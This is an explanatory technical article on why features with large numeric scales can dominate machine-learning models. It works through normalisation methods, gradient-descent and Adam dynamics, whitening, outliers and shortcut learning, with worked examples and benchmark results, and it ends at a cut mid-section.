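# When large-valued inputs dominate a machine-learning model: why normalisation can fail and how shortcuts follow

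## Attributes, scales and what it means for one to dominate

Machine-learning models often predict an outcome from several measured properties of a case. A bank's model might use an applicant's income, age and employment record to estimate whether the applicant will repay a loan. Each of these properties is an *attribute*. The data form a table with a row for each applicant. An attribute may take up one column, or many if it is coded as a set of yes-or-no answers, as occupation can be. The columns rarely share a unit. Incomes in dollars run to tens of thousands, while ages stop at about a hundred, and with many learning methods that difference alone changes the resulting model.

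*Input-scale dominance* occurs when a model relies on a feature more than the feature's usefulness justifies, because its values vary more than those of other features. A *feature* is any property that a model can extract from its input, whether a raw column or a pattern spread over many columns. Its *scale* is the typical size of its variation, usually measured by the standard deviation. "Input-scale dominance" is not an established term, so the evidence comes from several literatures that developed mostly separately: optimisation, penalised regression, the study of shortcuts, robot learning and attribution. Robot-learning researchers pool data sets from several sources, and a feature's average can differ between sources (a *source disparity*). An *attribution* is a score for how much each input contributed to a model's output.

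The simplest model of this kind is linear. It multiplies each attribute by a coefficient and adds up the results. A *loss* measures how far the predictions are from the known outcomes, commonly as the average squared error, and training searches for coefficients that make the loss small. *Gradient descent* does this in steps. At each step, it computes how steeply the loss changes with each coefficient, then moves each coefficient in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to that slope. Neural networks usually learn in the same way, with far more coefficients and with nonlinear functions between the layers.

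*Regularisation* adds to the loss a penalty on large coefficients, which discourages a model from fitting noise. The lasso penalises their absolute values, ridge regression penalises their squares, and the elastic net does both. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, write the quantity that the elastic net minimises as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|y - \beta_0 - \tilde{X}\beta\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|\beta\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2,$$

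where $y$ holds the outcomes, $\tilde{X}$ the table of (rescaled) inputs, $\beta_0$ a constant and $\beta$ the coefficients. The two $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties. With $\lambda_1 = 0$ the formula gives ridge regression, and with $\lambda_2 = 0$ it gives the lasso.

### Three loan applicants, and the usual cure

Some methods skip coefficients altogether. A nearest-neighbour model predicts the outcome of a new case by looking up the most similar cases in its data, and "similar" normally means a small straight-line distance between rows. Take three applicants:

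| Applicant | Income (dollars) | Age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 25 |
| B | 50,500 | 65 |
| C | 52,000 | 26 |

The distance from A to B is $\sqrt{500^2 + 40^2}$, or about 502. From A to C it is $\sqrt{2{,}000^2 + 1^2}$, or about 2,000. The model therefore treats a 25-year-old as most similar to a 65-year-old, because the income gap of 500 dollars contributes more than 99% of the squared distance between A and B, despite the age gap of 40 years. If incomes in the whole data set have a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars and ages have one of 12 years, dividing each column by its standard deviation puts A about 3.3 from B and about 0.13 from C, so C becomes the nearest neighbour.

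Even expressing income in thousands of dollars would have been enough. A would then be at a distance of 40 from B and about 2.2 from C, although nothing about the applicants would have changed.

The same thing happens with real data in *Importance of Feature Scaling*, a worked example from the developers of scikit-learn, a widely used software library. The example classifies wines by chemical measurements, including proline, an amino acid with values in the hundreds, and hue, with values in single digits. On raw data, differences in proline largely determine which wines count as neighbours. The example then compresses all the measurements into two by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Without rescaling, the first direction is almost entirely proline, and a classifier using the two compressed measurements gets 35% of the test wines right,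 about the same as guessing among three types of wine. It gets 96% right when the measurements are rescaled first.

*Normalisation* is the standard remedy. It replaces each value $x$ in a column by

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - c}{s},$$

where $c$ is a centre and $s$ a scale factor, both specific to that column. Analysts choose them in several ways, of which Larsson and Wallin list these among the common ones:

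| Name | Centre $c$ | Scale factor $s$ | Result on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation (z-scoring) | mean | standard deviation | mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Min-max scaling | smallest value | largest minus smallest value | smallest value 0, largest 1 |
| Maximum-absolute-value scaling | 0 | largest absolute value | all values between −1 and 1 |
| Robust scaling | median | interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) | median 0, interquartile range 1 |

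In the applicant example only $s$ matters, because subtracting the same $c$ from two incomes doesn't change their difference. Analysts compute $c$ and $s$ on the training data and apply the same numbers to every later case, so new data may fall outside the ranges in the table. In an example from scikit-learn's user guide, *Preprocessing data*, a column runs from −1 to 2 in training, and min-max scaling turns a later value of 4 into 1.67.

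These terms are used inconsistently. Some authors call any subtraction and division of this kind "standardisation", as Larsson and Wallin point out. In the scikit-learn guide, "normalization" means only rescaling each *row* to length one, which would not stop income from dominating age. *Whitening* gives all directions of the data equal variance and removes the correlations between columns, and column-by-column normalisation does neither.

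### Three claims in one word

"Income dominates the model" can mean that income has the largest numbers in the table. It can also mean that income drives training, because the adjustments that gradient descent makes, especially early on, respond mostly to it. Or it can mean that the finished model depends on income, so that its predictions would get much worse without it. In practice people slide from one claim to another. Google's introductory course page *Numerical data* compares two features, one with ten times the range of the other. It describes the wider one as ten times more "important" to the model at the start of training, and adds that the resulting model may be suboptimal. That may well be true, though the page suggests that a factor of ten will do little damage. Each step, from range to training and from training to the finished model, still needs its own argument.

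An attribute with large values does not necessarily have much influence on training. Its values may vary little. A column for the year of application holds numbers above 2,000, larger than any age, but two applications may differ by only one year. More importantly, scale does not affect some methods. A decision tree splits cases at thresholds, such as an income above 48,000 dollars. Converting the incomes to cents changes the threshold to 4,800,000, but the same applicants fall on each side.

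Pinheiro, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, tested this on a large scale, with 14 algorithms, 12 ways of rescaling and 16 data sets. One of the data sets describes 13,611 dry beans by 16 measurements, from which a model has to tell seven varieties apart. The share of test beans that each method classified correctly was:

| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
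|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Support vector machine (separates classes by the widest margin) | 0.580 | 0.926 |
| Neural network | 0.298 | 0.933 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.924 | 0.923 |
| LightGBM (trees built in sequence) | 0.928 | 0.926 |

The tree methods used the same unevenly scaled inputs as the other methods and lost no accuracy. Scale clearly affected the other methods, but accuracy figures cannot show which measurement was responsible.

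Even if an attribute drives the training, the finished model may not depend on it. Ordinary least squares, which is linear regression without a penalty, is an example. StatLect's *Ridge regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows that doubling a column halves its least-squares coefficient. A coefficient of 0.00002 per dollar and one of 0.02 per thousand dollars therefore give identical predictions. If gradient descent runs until the squared error can fall no further, and no column duplicates information in the others, it reaches the same model whichever attribute drove the early steps. Stopping early or adding a penalty removes this guarantee. Ridge regression penalises the square of the coefficient, and the square of 0.00002 is a million times smaller than the square of 0.02. Income in dollars is therefore barely penalised, and the choice of unit changes the predictions.

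The ridge example also shows that a finished model can depend on the scale of its inputs even when it isn't trained in steps, because a formula gives the ridge solution directly. Nearest-neighbour models involve almost no training, and they are among the worst affected.

How would one tell that a finished model depends on income? The raw coefficient is a poor guide, as 0.00002 looks negligible and may not be. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define *model reliance* as a ratio:

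$$MR = \frac{\text{expected loss with the attribute scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}.$$

Scrambling gives each applicant the income of another applicant chosen at random. The column keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about who repays. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on income, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The measure has the advantage of not depending on the units used.

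Many models may predict almost equally well yet rely on different attributes. Fisher and colleagues list data processing as one of the choices that can lead two analysts to different models within such a group. A choice of scaling could therefore shift a model's reliance from one attribute to another with little change in its test accuracy.

### When the reliance does harm

Heavy reliance on one attribute is not a fault in itself. If income is the best available predictor of repayment, a good model should rely on it heavily. Raw scales sometimes happen to work better than equal ones. Pinheiro and colleagues also predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements, and standardisation lowered the share of variance explained by the nearest-neighbour model from 0.52 to 0.47. They used default settings and a single split into training and test data, so this result is weak evidence.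 According to scikit-learn's documentation, this can happen because rescaling amplifies noise when the columns with small values are mostly noise. Dominance does harm when the model relies on an attribute more than its predictive value justifies, or when the attribute stops being predictive under new conditions.

The modern discussion of attributes that lose their predictive value goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world ones. In its toy example, a small neural network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but drops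 to random guessing once the positions vary, because it has learned location, not shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the training pictures, so no test on similar pictures can reveal which of them a model uses. In a less artificial case the paper describes, a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

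A *shortcut* is a feature that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. A *core feature* is one that the designers intend the model to use and that stays reliable in new conditions. Geirhos and colleagues admit that what the designers intend is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still finds no unified formal definition in the field.

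The cost of a shortcut is easier to pin down. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) derives it for models that choose an algorithm for a problem from numerical descriptions of that problem. Let $h$ be the model's output and $\bar{h}$ the same output averaged over the values of the unreliable feature, with the core features held fixed. In the new conditions, with $y$ the right answer,

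$$E[(h-y)^2] = E[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + E[(h-\bar{h})^2].$$

The last term only adds error. If the unreliable feature pushes the output 0.2 above or below its average, the mean squared error rises by 0.04, and removing the model's reliance on the feature would eliminate that increase. The derivation assumes that the feature no longer has any relation to the right answer. If some of the relation remains, the argument applies only to the part that has been lost.

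To tell whether a model relies on an attribute more than its usefulness justifies, we need a different comparison and two more terms, both from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the correct answer in the training data. For a yes-or-no question with answers coded as +1 and −1, it is the probability that the feature's sign matches the answer, so a feature with a predictivity of 0.5 is no better than chance and one with 0.9 is right nine times in ten. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity. Scale matters here because one of the ways the paper makes a feature more available is to multiply it by a larger factor.

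Hermann and colleagues call the more available but less predictive of two features the shortcut. This use of the word is slightly different because it refers to the training data rather than to later failure. When the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut, so they do not treat every use of it as a mistake. They measure *shortcut bias* as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the optimal classifier. By this standard, a bank's model relies too much on income only if it relies on income more than the optimal classifier for the same data would.

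Availability is less clearly defined than predictivity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses both terms and gives a one-line formula for predictivity, but describes availability as much harder to define mathematically, partly because researchers disagree about what makes a feature "simple". The two are also less separate in measurements than in theory. In the experiments in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the right answer. Multiplying an input column by a factor avoids most of these problems, because an experimenter can change the factor without changing the column's relation to the answer.

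## How a large-valued attribute takes over training

Linear regression with two attributes is enough to show why gradient descent favours large values. Suppose that the attributes $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and centred (each has a mean of zero), and that the outcome is $y = w_1^*x_1 + w_2^*x_2$ plus some unrelated noise. Training starts with both coefficients at zero and should end near $w_1^*$ and $w_2^*$. If the loss is half the average squared error, its slope for coefficient $w_j$ is

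$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -E[x_j(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)] = \sigma_j^2\,(w_j - w_j^*),$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of $x_j$. The other attribute drops out because the product of two independent centred attributes averages zero. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a learning rate $\eta$, so after one step the error left in the coefficient is

$$(1 - \eta\sigma_j^2)\,(w_j - w_j^*).$$

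Each step multiplies each coefficient's error by a constant factor, and these factors differ only because the variances differ. Both coefficients share one learning rate, and the larger variance limits how high that rate can be. Once $\eta\sigma_j^2$ exceeds 2, the factor falls below −1 and the error in that coefficient grows in magnitude with every step.

Suppose the two attributes have standard deviations of 100 and 1, and true coefficients of 0.01 and 1. They are equally useful, since a change of one standard deviation in either moves the outcome by 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the first coefficient by $1 - 0.0001 \times 10{,}000 = 0$, so the coefficient is correct after a single step. Each step multiplies the error in the second by 0.9999, so halving that error takes about 6,900 steps.

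| Steps | First coefficient learned | Second coefficient learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 6,900 | 100% | 50% |
| 46,000 | 100% | 99% |

Tuning the learning rate hardly helps. It has to stay below 0.0002, and even just under that limit the second coefficient's error takes about 3,500 steps to halve, while the first coefficient oscillates around its target.

The speed at which training adjusts a coefficient towards its ideal value depends on the square of its input's scale. Ross, Mineiro and Langford (2014) explain why in *Normalized online learning*. If an analyst multiplies an input by $s$, the slope for its coefficient becomes $s$ times larger and the ideal coefficient $s$ times smaller. Training then takes longer steps over a shorter distance, so a tenfold difference in scale makes a hundredfold difference in speed. The paper's example of an arbitrary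 unit is the land that comes with a house, which a data set may record in acres or in square feet. An acre is 43,560 square feet, so at a given learning rate the switch to square feet speeds up learning of that coefficient by a factor of about 1.9 billion.

### When the head start disappears and when it lasts

When ordinary least squares has a single best solution, the large-valued attribute's head start only delays convergence to it. Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, illustrates this by running gradient descent on the same noiseless data with and without standardisation. The two runs move toward the same coefficients by different paths, and stopping both after 20 steps gives two different models.

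Training often stops early, because the budget runs out or because the error on held-out data has begun to rise. In the example above, a model stopped after 1,000 steps gives the first attribute its full weight and the second less than a tenth of its proper weight, though both are equally useful. The finished model therefore shows input-scale dominance, which more careful tuning would not have removed. Larsson points out that changing the learning rate can exactly undo a rescaling of all columns by the same factor, but in general no single learning rate can undo a change in their scales relative to each other.

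Scale also lasts in penalised models and nearest-neighbour methods, as the previous section showed.

The remaining case is a model with more coefficients than training cases, which is common for neural networks. Many settings of the coefficients then fit the data perfectly, and the training method determines which one comes out. The smallest example has one observation and two inputs. Let the inputs be (100, 1) and the outcome 10,001. The coefficients (100.01, 0) fit exactly, and so do (0, 10,001), although the first pair ignores the second input and the second pair ignores the first. Gradient descent from zero finds neither. Every slope it computes is a multiple of the inputs (100, 1), so the coefficients can only move along that line, and they stop at

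$$(w_1, w_2) = \frac{10{,}001}{100^2 + 1^2}\,(100, 1) = (100, 1).$$

This is the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The first input contributes $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ to the prediction and the second contributes 1, so the first accounts for 99.99% of it. Nothing in the data supports that split, and longer training will not change it because the error is already zero. If the analyst had divided the first input by 100, each input would have contributed half. If the second input was the one that mattered, the model trained on raw inputs will predict 1 for a new case with inputs (0, 1), which is badly wrong.

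Whether nonlinear networks behave like this is a question for experiments, which a later section takes up.

### Decision trees and the scaling benchmark

As the loan example showed, changing an attribute's units moves no case across a decision tree's thresholds. It doesn't affect how the tree grows either, because the algorithm tries thresholds in each column and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, a choice that depends only on which cases fall on each side. In practice, units can make a slight difference because of rounding and because some programs, such as LightGBM, sort the values into bins before they look for thresholds. A tree can still rely on a shortcut that separates the training cases well, and tree importance scores have their own biases.

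Pinheiro and colleagues, whose benchmark supplied the dry-bean figures in the previous section, tested all this on nine classification and seven regression data sets from a public repository. They trained each algorithm on 70% of the cases and tested it on the other 30%, once without rescaling and once with each of the 12 methods. They computed the scale factors from the training cases alone, so no information leaked from the test set. The regression results below are the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain, on raw and then on standardised inputs. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

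| Data set | Nearest neighbours | Support vector machine | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 0.17 → 0.33 | −0.11 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Wine quality | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.16 → 0.38 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Air quality | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

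The random forest results barely change, as the argument implies. Even the largest changes on other data sets are small in absolute terms. On a data set of glass fragments, for instance, the forest classified 49 of 65 test cases correctly on raw inputs, 50 after standardisation and 51 after robust scaling.

The other columns are less regular. Standardisation more than doubled the support vector machine's score on concrete but raised its mean squared error on air quality from 5.8 to 125.8. This may be because the method includes a penalty. The benchmark kept every algorithm at its default settings, and a penalty of fixed strength has a different effect once the inputs change scale. Pinheiro and colleagues list the lack of tuning among their limitations. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that units don't affect trees but often affect the other methods, and weaker evidence of how much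 a careful analyst would gain from any particular rescaling.

### Large values on the output side

A model that predicts several quantities at once can have the same problem with its targets. Mounmo, Chien and Mitrovic (2026), in *Shape*, trained a network on 61,052 computer-aided designs of industrial parts. They laid a grid over each part and described the surface near each grid cell with 28 numbers: the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of its position, orientation and curvature. The network had to predict these numbers for the half of the cells hidden from it.

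The position targets had standard deviations of around 0.05, while the curvature targets had standard deviations of up to 711 because sharp edges have extreme curvature. With a squared-error loss, an error of one standard deviation in the most variable target adds about 200 million times as much to the loss as an error of one standard deviation in the least variable target. The raw loss was about 43,400, while the other losses in the same project were around 1.

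Mounmo and colleagues first suspected the squaring. They tried a loss called Smooth-L1, which squares small errors but lets large ones count only in proportion to their size. They also tried standardising each of the 28 targets, and then ran all four combinations:

| Loss | Targets | Variance explained | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | raw | 0.133 | 76.1% |
| Smooth-L1 | raw | 0.061 | 87.6% |
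| Squared error | standardised | 0.777 | 96.7% |
| Smooth-L1 | standardised | 0.702 | 97.1% |

The last column comes from a separate test where the network had to match a part to a distorted copy of itself among 2,048 candidates. It is a safer basis for comparing rows than explained variance, which the researchers measured on raw targets in the first two rows and on standardised targets in the others. Each combination had only one run, but the gap between raw and standardised targets is much larger than the gap between the two losses once the targets are standardised.

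Mounmo and colleagues' figures suggest that when the network was trained on raw targets, the large curvature values dominated training, but the network did not learn them well. They conclude instead that it learned a few curvature numbers well and neglected the rest. Nearly all the variance in the raw targets comes from curvature, so explained variance almost entirely measures how well the network predicts curvature, and it was only 0.133.

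### Adam and its separate step sizes

The *Shape* network used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which is the most common training method for neural networks. Adam is meant to deal with uneven slopes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a single learning rate is too small in directions where the loss is nearly flat and risks overshooting where it is steep, and that giving each coefficient its own rate solves this with little computation. Adam keeps a running average of each coefficient's recent slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A coefficient whose slopes are consistently a thousand times larger than another's therefore takes steps of about the same size.

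Dividing each coefficient's slope by its typical size could not help much in the *Shape* case. Most coefficients in the network contribute to all 28 predictions, so the slope for each is a sum over the 28 targets, and curvature dominates that sum. Dividing the sum leaves each target's share of it unchanged.

On the input side Adam does help, but only halfway. When training uses one case at a time, the slope for $w_j$ is the prediction error times $x_j$, up to sign. Its typical size is roughly $r\sigma_j$, where $r$ is the typical prediction error. The average slope is still $\sigma_j^2(w_j - w_j^*)$, and division by $r\sigma_j$ leaves

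$$\frac{\sigma_j}{r}\,(w_j - w_j^*).$$

With Adam, a coefficient's learning speed depends on its input's standard deviation instead of its variance. If the standard deviations are 100 and 1, the first coefficient's advantage falls from 10,000 to 100. More generally, *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (2025) shows that for linear regression on single cases, Adam's scaling is equivalent to dividing by the square root of the loss's curvature, up to factors that depend on the current loss. The curvature here is the variance $\sigma_j^2$, so Adam would have to divide by the full variance to cancel its effect completely.

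The result is the same in the example with a single observation. The slopes for the two coefficients are always in the ratio 100 to 1, so Adam's division makes their steps equal, and both coefficients rise together from zero to about 99.02. The first input still gets 99% of the credit, compared with 99.99% without the division.

Ross and colleagues had identified this weakness in AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam in which each coefficient also has its own rate. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) explains that AdaGrad's steps do not depend on the units of each slope, but the ideal coefficient still changes with those units. Ross and colleagues propose also dividing each coefficient's step by the largest value seen so far in its column, which cancels the other factor of scale. In their experiments, this gave large gains on unnormalised data but made little difference when the data was already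 normalised.

In the benchmark by Pinheiro and colleagues, the neural network used scikit-learn's default settings, which include the Adam optimiser, but it still did far worse on the raw bean measurements than on the standardised ones. Training took 0.34 seconds on the raw data and 2.42 seconds on the standardised data, so the raw run probably stopped early because the loss was no longer improving.

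Adam also works column by column, which limits it when the uneven directions cut across the columns. Suppose that two columns each have a variance of 5,000.5 and are almost perfectly correlated, so that the data have a variance of 10,000 along the diagonal where both rise together and only 1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Gradient descent learns the first combination 10,000 times faster than the second, as in the two-attribute example, but giving each column its own rate changes nothing because the columns look identical when taken separately. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) shows more generally that rescaling each axis by its own curvature removes the imbalance entirely when the steep direction lies along one coefficient's axis, but has no effect when the same landscape is rotated by 45 degrees. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*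 (2026), a review, describes the same limitation. Even in the unrotated case, removing the imbalance entirely requires dividing by the full curvature, and by the calculation above Adam's division falls short of that. However, the rotated example may understate how well Adam can do, since *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* constructs a misaligned regression problem in which Adam adjusts its effective step sizes during training and converges faster than methods that rescale each axis by its curvature.

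### Does Adam change which features a model uses?

If Adam reduces the head start of large-scale features, networks trained with it might rely less on shortcuts. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these networks rely less on shortcuts than networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is ordinary gradient descent on small random batches of cases. In one experiment, networks learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Every zero had a red patch in the corner, and every one and two had a green patch. When the researchers swapped the colours in the test pictures, the network trained with SGD got 66.6% right and the one trained with Adam got 86%.

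In a harder test, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or a truck in the bottom half. The digit agreed with the right answer 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. Vasudeva and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the group of test pictures it handled worst, which was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Random guessing between the two answers would have scored 50%, so both networks were still following the digit most of the time.

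Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, varied the scale of the shortcut, which neither of these experiments does, and their results were less favourable to Adam. They added a single bright pixel to pictures of handwritten digits, in a position that revealed the digit, and changed its intensity from run to run. They then measured how well each network recognised digits without the pixel. They compared SGD with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update equally large in all the directions of a weight matrix. SGD did better than both when the pixel was faint and worse than both when it was intense.

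Their explanation fits the derivation at the start of this section. SGD learns the stronger feature first. When the pixel is faint, the stronger feature is the digit, which is the core feature, so SGD's preference protects against the shortcut. When the pixel is intense, it becomes the stronger feature, and an optimiser that learns everything at a similar pace helps. Equal speeds are therefore an advantage only when the large-scale feature is the shortcut. However, Dragutinović and colleagues compare each network at the point in training where it does best on pictures without the pixel, and someone who does not know about the shortcut would have no such pictures to find that point.

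In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) found hardly any benefit from Adam on a task built around one concentrated cue. The right answer was the majority vote of 17 independent signals, and the cue agreed with it about 90% of the time in training and half the time in testing. Adam's test accuracy was 0.28 percentage points higher than that of SGD with momentum (which carries over part of each previous step), but in some runs it was lower. On test cases where the cue was wrong, the networks scored 36% with momentum SGD, 38% with Adam and 25% with Muon. When Zhang and Liu removed the cue from training, all three reached about 80%, so the networks were able to learn the signals. On a second task with a weaker cue, Muon depended on the cue least and Adam most. The two tasks differ in several ways, and Zhang and Liu do not attribute the reversal to any one of them.

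Together, these results don't support choosing Adam to protect against dominant inputs. Adam narrows the gap in learning speed between columns with large and small values, but the effect on the finished model depends on the data.

### Whitening, and what it may destroy

Whitening goes further than any of these methods because it also removes the imbalance caused by correlations between columns, which per-column rates miss. In the linear model, all errors then shrink by the same factor, and training is fast. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) argue in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* that whitening can harm generalisation, the ability to do well on new cases.

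Their argument covers any network in which every input feeds every unit of the first layer and the initial weights favour no direction. Let $X$ hold the training inputs, with one column per case, and let $Z = WX$ be the first layer's output, where $W$ holds its weights. A step of gradient descent changes $W$ by a multiple of $\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}X^\top$, and so it changes the output to

$$Z - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\,K, \qquad K = X^\top X.$$

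The inputs enter only through $K$, which records the similarity of every pair of cases (the sum of the products of their inputs). The network can learn about the training inputs only from these similarities and the right answers.

When there are no more cases than input dimensions, whitening turns $K$ into the identity matrix. Every case is then equally dissimilar to every other, so a picture of a truck is no closer to a picture of another truck than to one of a frog. If the analyst whitens the training and test cases together, predictions for the test cases cannot be better than chance. If the analyst whitens using only the training cases, the network can at most interpolate between them.

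When the number of cases $n$ exceeds the number of dimensions $d$, whitening removes only part of the information that can affect the predictions. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are needed to hold this information. The count is $nd - (d^2-d)/2$ for raw data and at most $(n-d)d$ after whitening. For 200 cases in 100 dimensions, it drops from 15,050 to 10,000, or by about a third. For 1,000 cases in the same number of dimensions, it drops from 95,050 to 90,000, or by about 5%. With far more cases than dimensions, the effect should become negligible.

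That count doesn't show whether the lost numbers were useful, but the linear model gives a reason to think they often are. Gradient descent learns the high-variance directions first. If those carry the signal and the low-variance directions are mostly noise, stopping early keeps the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening makes the model learn both at the same speed. The least-squares solution at the end of training is the same either way, so whitening harms models that stop training before they reach it.

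The experiments mostly agree with the theory. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, fully connected networks performed at chance when the researchers whitened all the data and there were fewer cases than dimensions. Even with about ten times as many cases as dimensions, a 20% gap in performance remained between raw and whitened data, more than the counting argument might suggest. Convolutional networks, which the proof does not cover, also did worse on whitened pictures. Whitening did speed up training, by a factor of about a hundred on large data sets.

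For linear least squares, Newton's method, which divides each step by the full curvature of the loss, is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened data and has the same drawback. Wadia and colleagues tested a compromise between a Newton-type method and plain gradient descent on 10,240 pictures. Every mixture they tried trained faster than gradient descent alone. Intermediate mixtures, which equalise only partially, also had a lower test loss than either extreme.

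Larsson's paper examines a similar trade-off for column-by-column scaling instead of whitening. It compares predictions from raw and standardised training where a rare attribute is present, using the best learning rate and stopping time for each within a fixed number of cases. Standardisation is better when the rare, low-variance attribute carries most of the signal, and raw training is better when the common one does. If the same holds for whitening, the harm that Wadia and colleagues found arises when the directions that vary most are also the informative ones, rather than whenever scales are equalised.

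That condition is more plausible for pictures than for a bank's table. All the pixels in a picture share a unit, so if some patterns vary more than others, the difference comes from the pictures themselves. Whether income varies more than age depends on whether the bank records income in dollars or in thousands of dollars, and there is no reason to expect that choice to separate signal from noise. But whitening also removes the correlations between columns, which do not depend on units.

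## What normalising each column leaves unequal

Column-by-column normalisation uses two numbers per column, the centre $c$ and the scale factor $s$, so it can set at most two of the column's statistics, such as the mean and the standard deviation. It leaves the shape of each column's distribution and the column's relation to the outcome unchanged, so columns can still differ in both. It also does not correct for one attribute occupying more columns than another, or for later data differing from the training data.

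### Extreme values

Suppose that a column holds 99 values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one value of 10,000, perhaps because someone typed two extra zeros. Five common transformations give:

| Transformation | The 99 ordinary values | The value 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | 0 to 0.01 | 1 |
| Standardisation | −0.15 to −0.05 | 9.95 |
| Robust scaling | −1.00 to 0.98 | 197 |
| Logarithm of $1 + x$, then min-max scaling | 0 to 0.50 | 1 |
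| Rank divided by 100 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 1 |

After min-max scaling, the ordinary values fill a hundredth of the range. After standardisation, their standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with about 1 for an attribute without outliers. The attribute then contributes less than a thousandth as much to squared distance as the others do, so it has almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour model for 99 of the 100 cases.

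A linear model has a different problem: the column's coefficient mostly reflects the one extreme case, which supplies 99% of the standardised column's variance. Gradient descent still adjusts that coefficient as fast as any other, because the column has a variance of 1. No choice of $c$ and $s$ can change the 99%, because scaling preserves the shape of a distribution, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

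The same tutorial recommends robust scaling for skewed data. In the example, it gives the ordinary values a useful spread but leaves the outlier at 197 and the column's standard deviation at nearly 20. The column then has almost 400 times the variance of a standardised column and limits the learning rate for all the others, as the attribute with large values did in the previous section. Robust scaling therefore works better for gradient descent if the analyst also clips the result by setting every value beyond some limit to that limit.

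Robust scaling can also fail when at least half of a column's values are identical, because the interquartile range can then be zero and the formula would divide by it. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (Barkov et al., 2025) follows a common recipe that sets the scale factor to one in that case and only subtracts the median. If a bank did this with a column of past arrears in dollars, zero for most applicants, the column would stay in raw dollars next to columns with a spread of about one.

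*Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction* (2026) tested clipping on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Some values were hundreds of times larger than the mean, often because an electrode had come loose or a nurse or technician had adjusted it. The researchers compared min-max scaling over the full range with versions that clipped values at the 1st and 99th percentiles or at the 5th and 95th, each with and without a logarithm. Clipping at the 1st and 99th percentiles, without a logarithm, did best on validation data. Clipping discards the differences among extreme values, which does little harm when those values are measurement errors. But a bank that clipped loan sizes would lose the differences among its largest loans, where mistakes cost the most.

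The logarithm loses no information, but it turns ratios into differences, so 5,000 and 10,000 are as far apart as 1 and 2. The analyst also has to decide what to do with zeros and negative values. Ranking keeps only the order. In the example, 10,000 ends up one step above 100, and 100 is one step above the next value down. The tanh transformation in the benchmark by Pinheiro and colleagues noticeably compresses only values that are tens of standard deviations from the mean. The tanh function levels off at both ends, but the formula first multiplies the standardised value by 0.01. It maps the outlier in the example to 0.55 and all the ordinary values to between 0.499 and 0.500.

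Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) came across the problem in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, while studying language models that are given documents to consult along with each question. They proved that a simplified attention layer, the component that combines parts of the model's input, can reproduce one step of gradient descent on a simple version of this task. They then tested whether the match holds in a nonlinear network, using four ordinary numerical data sets with the training rows in place of documents. They normalised the inputs in four ways.

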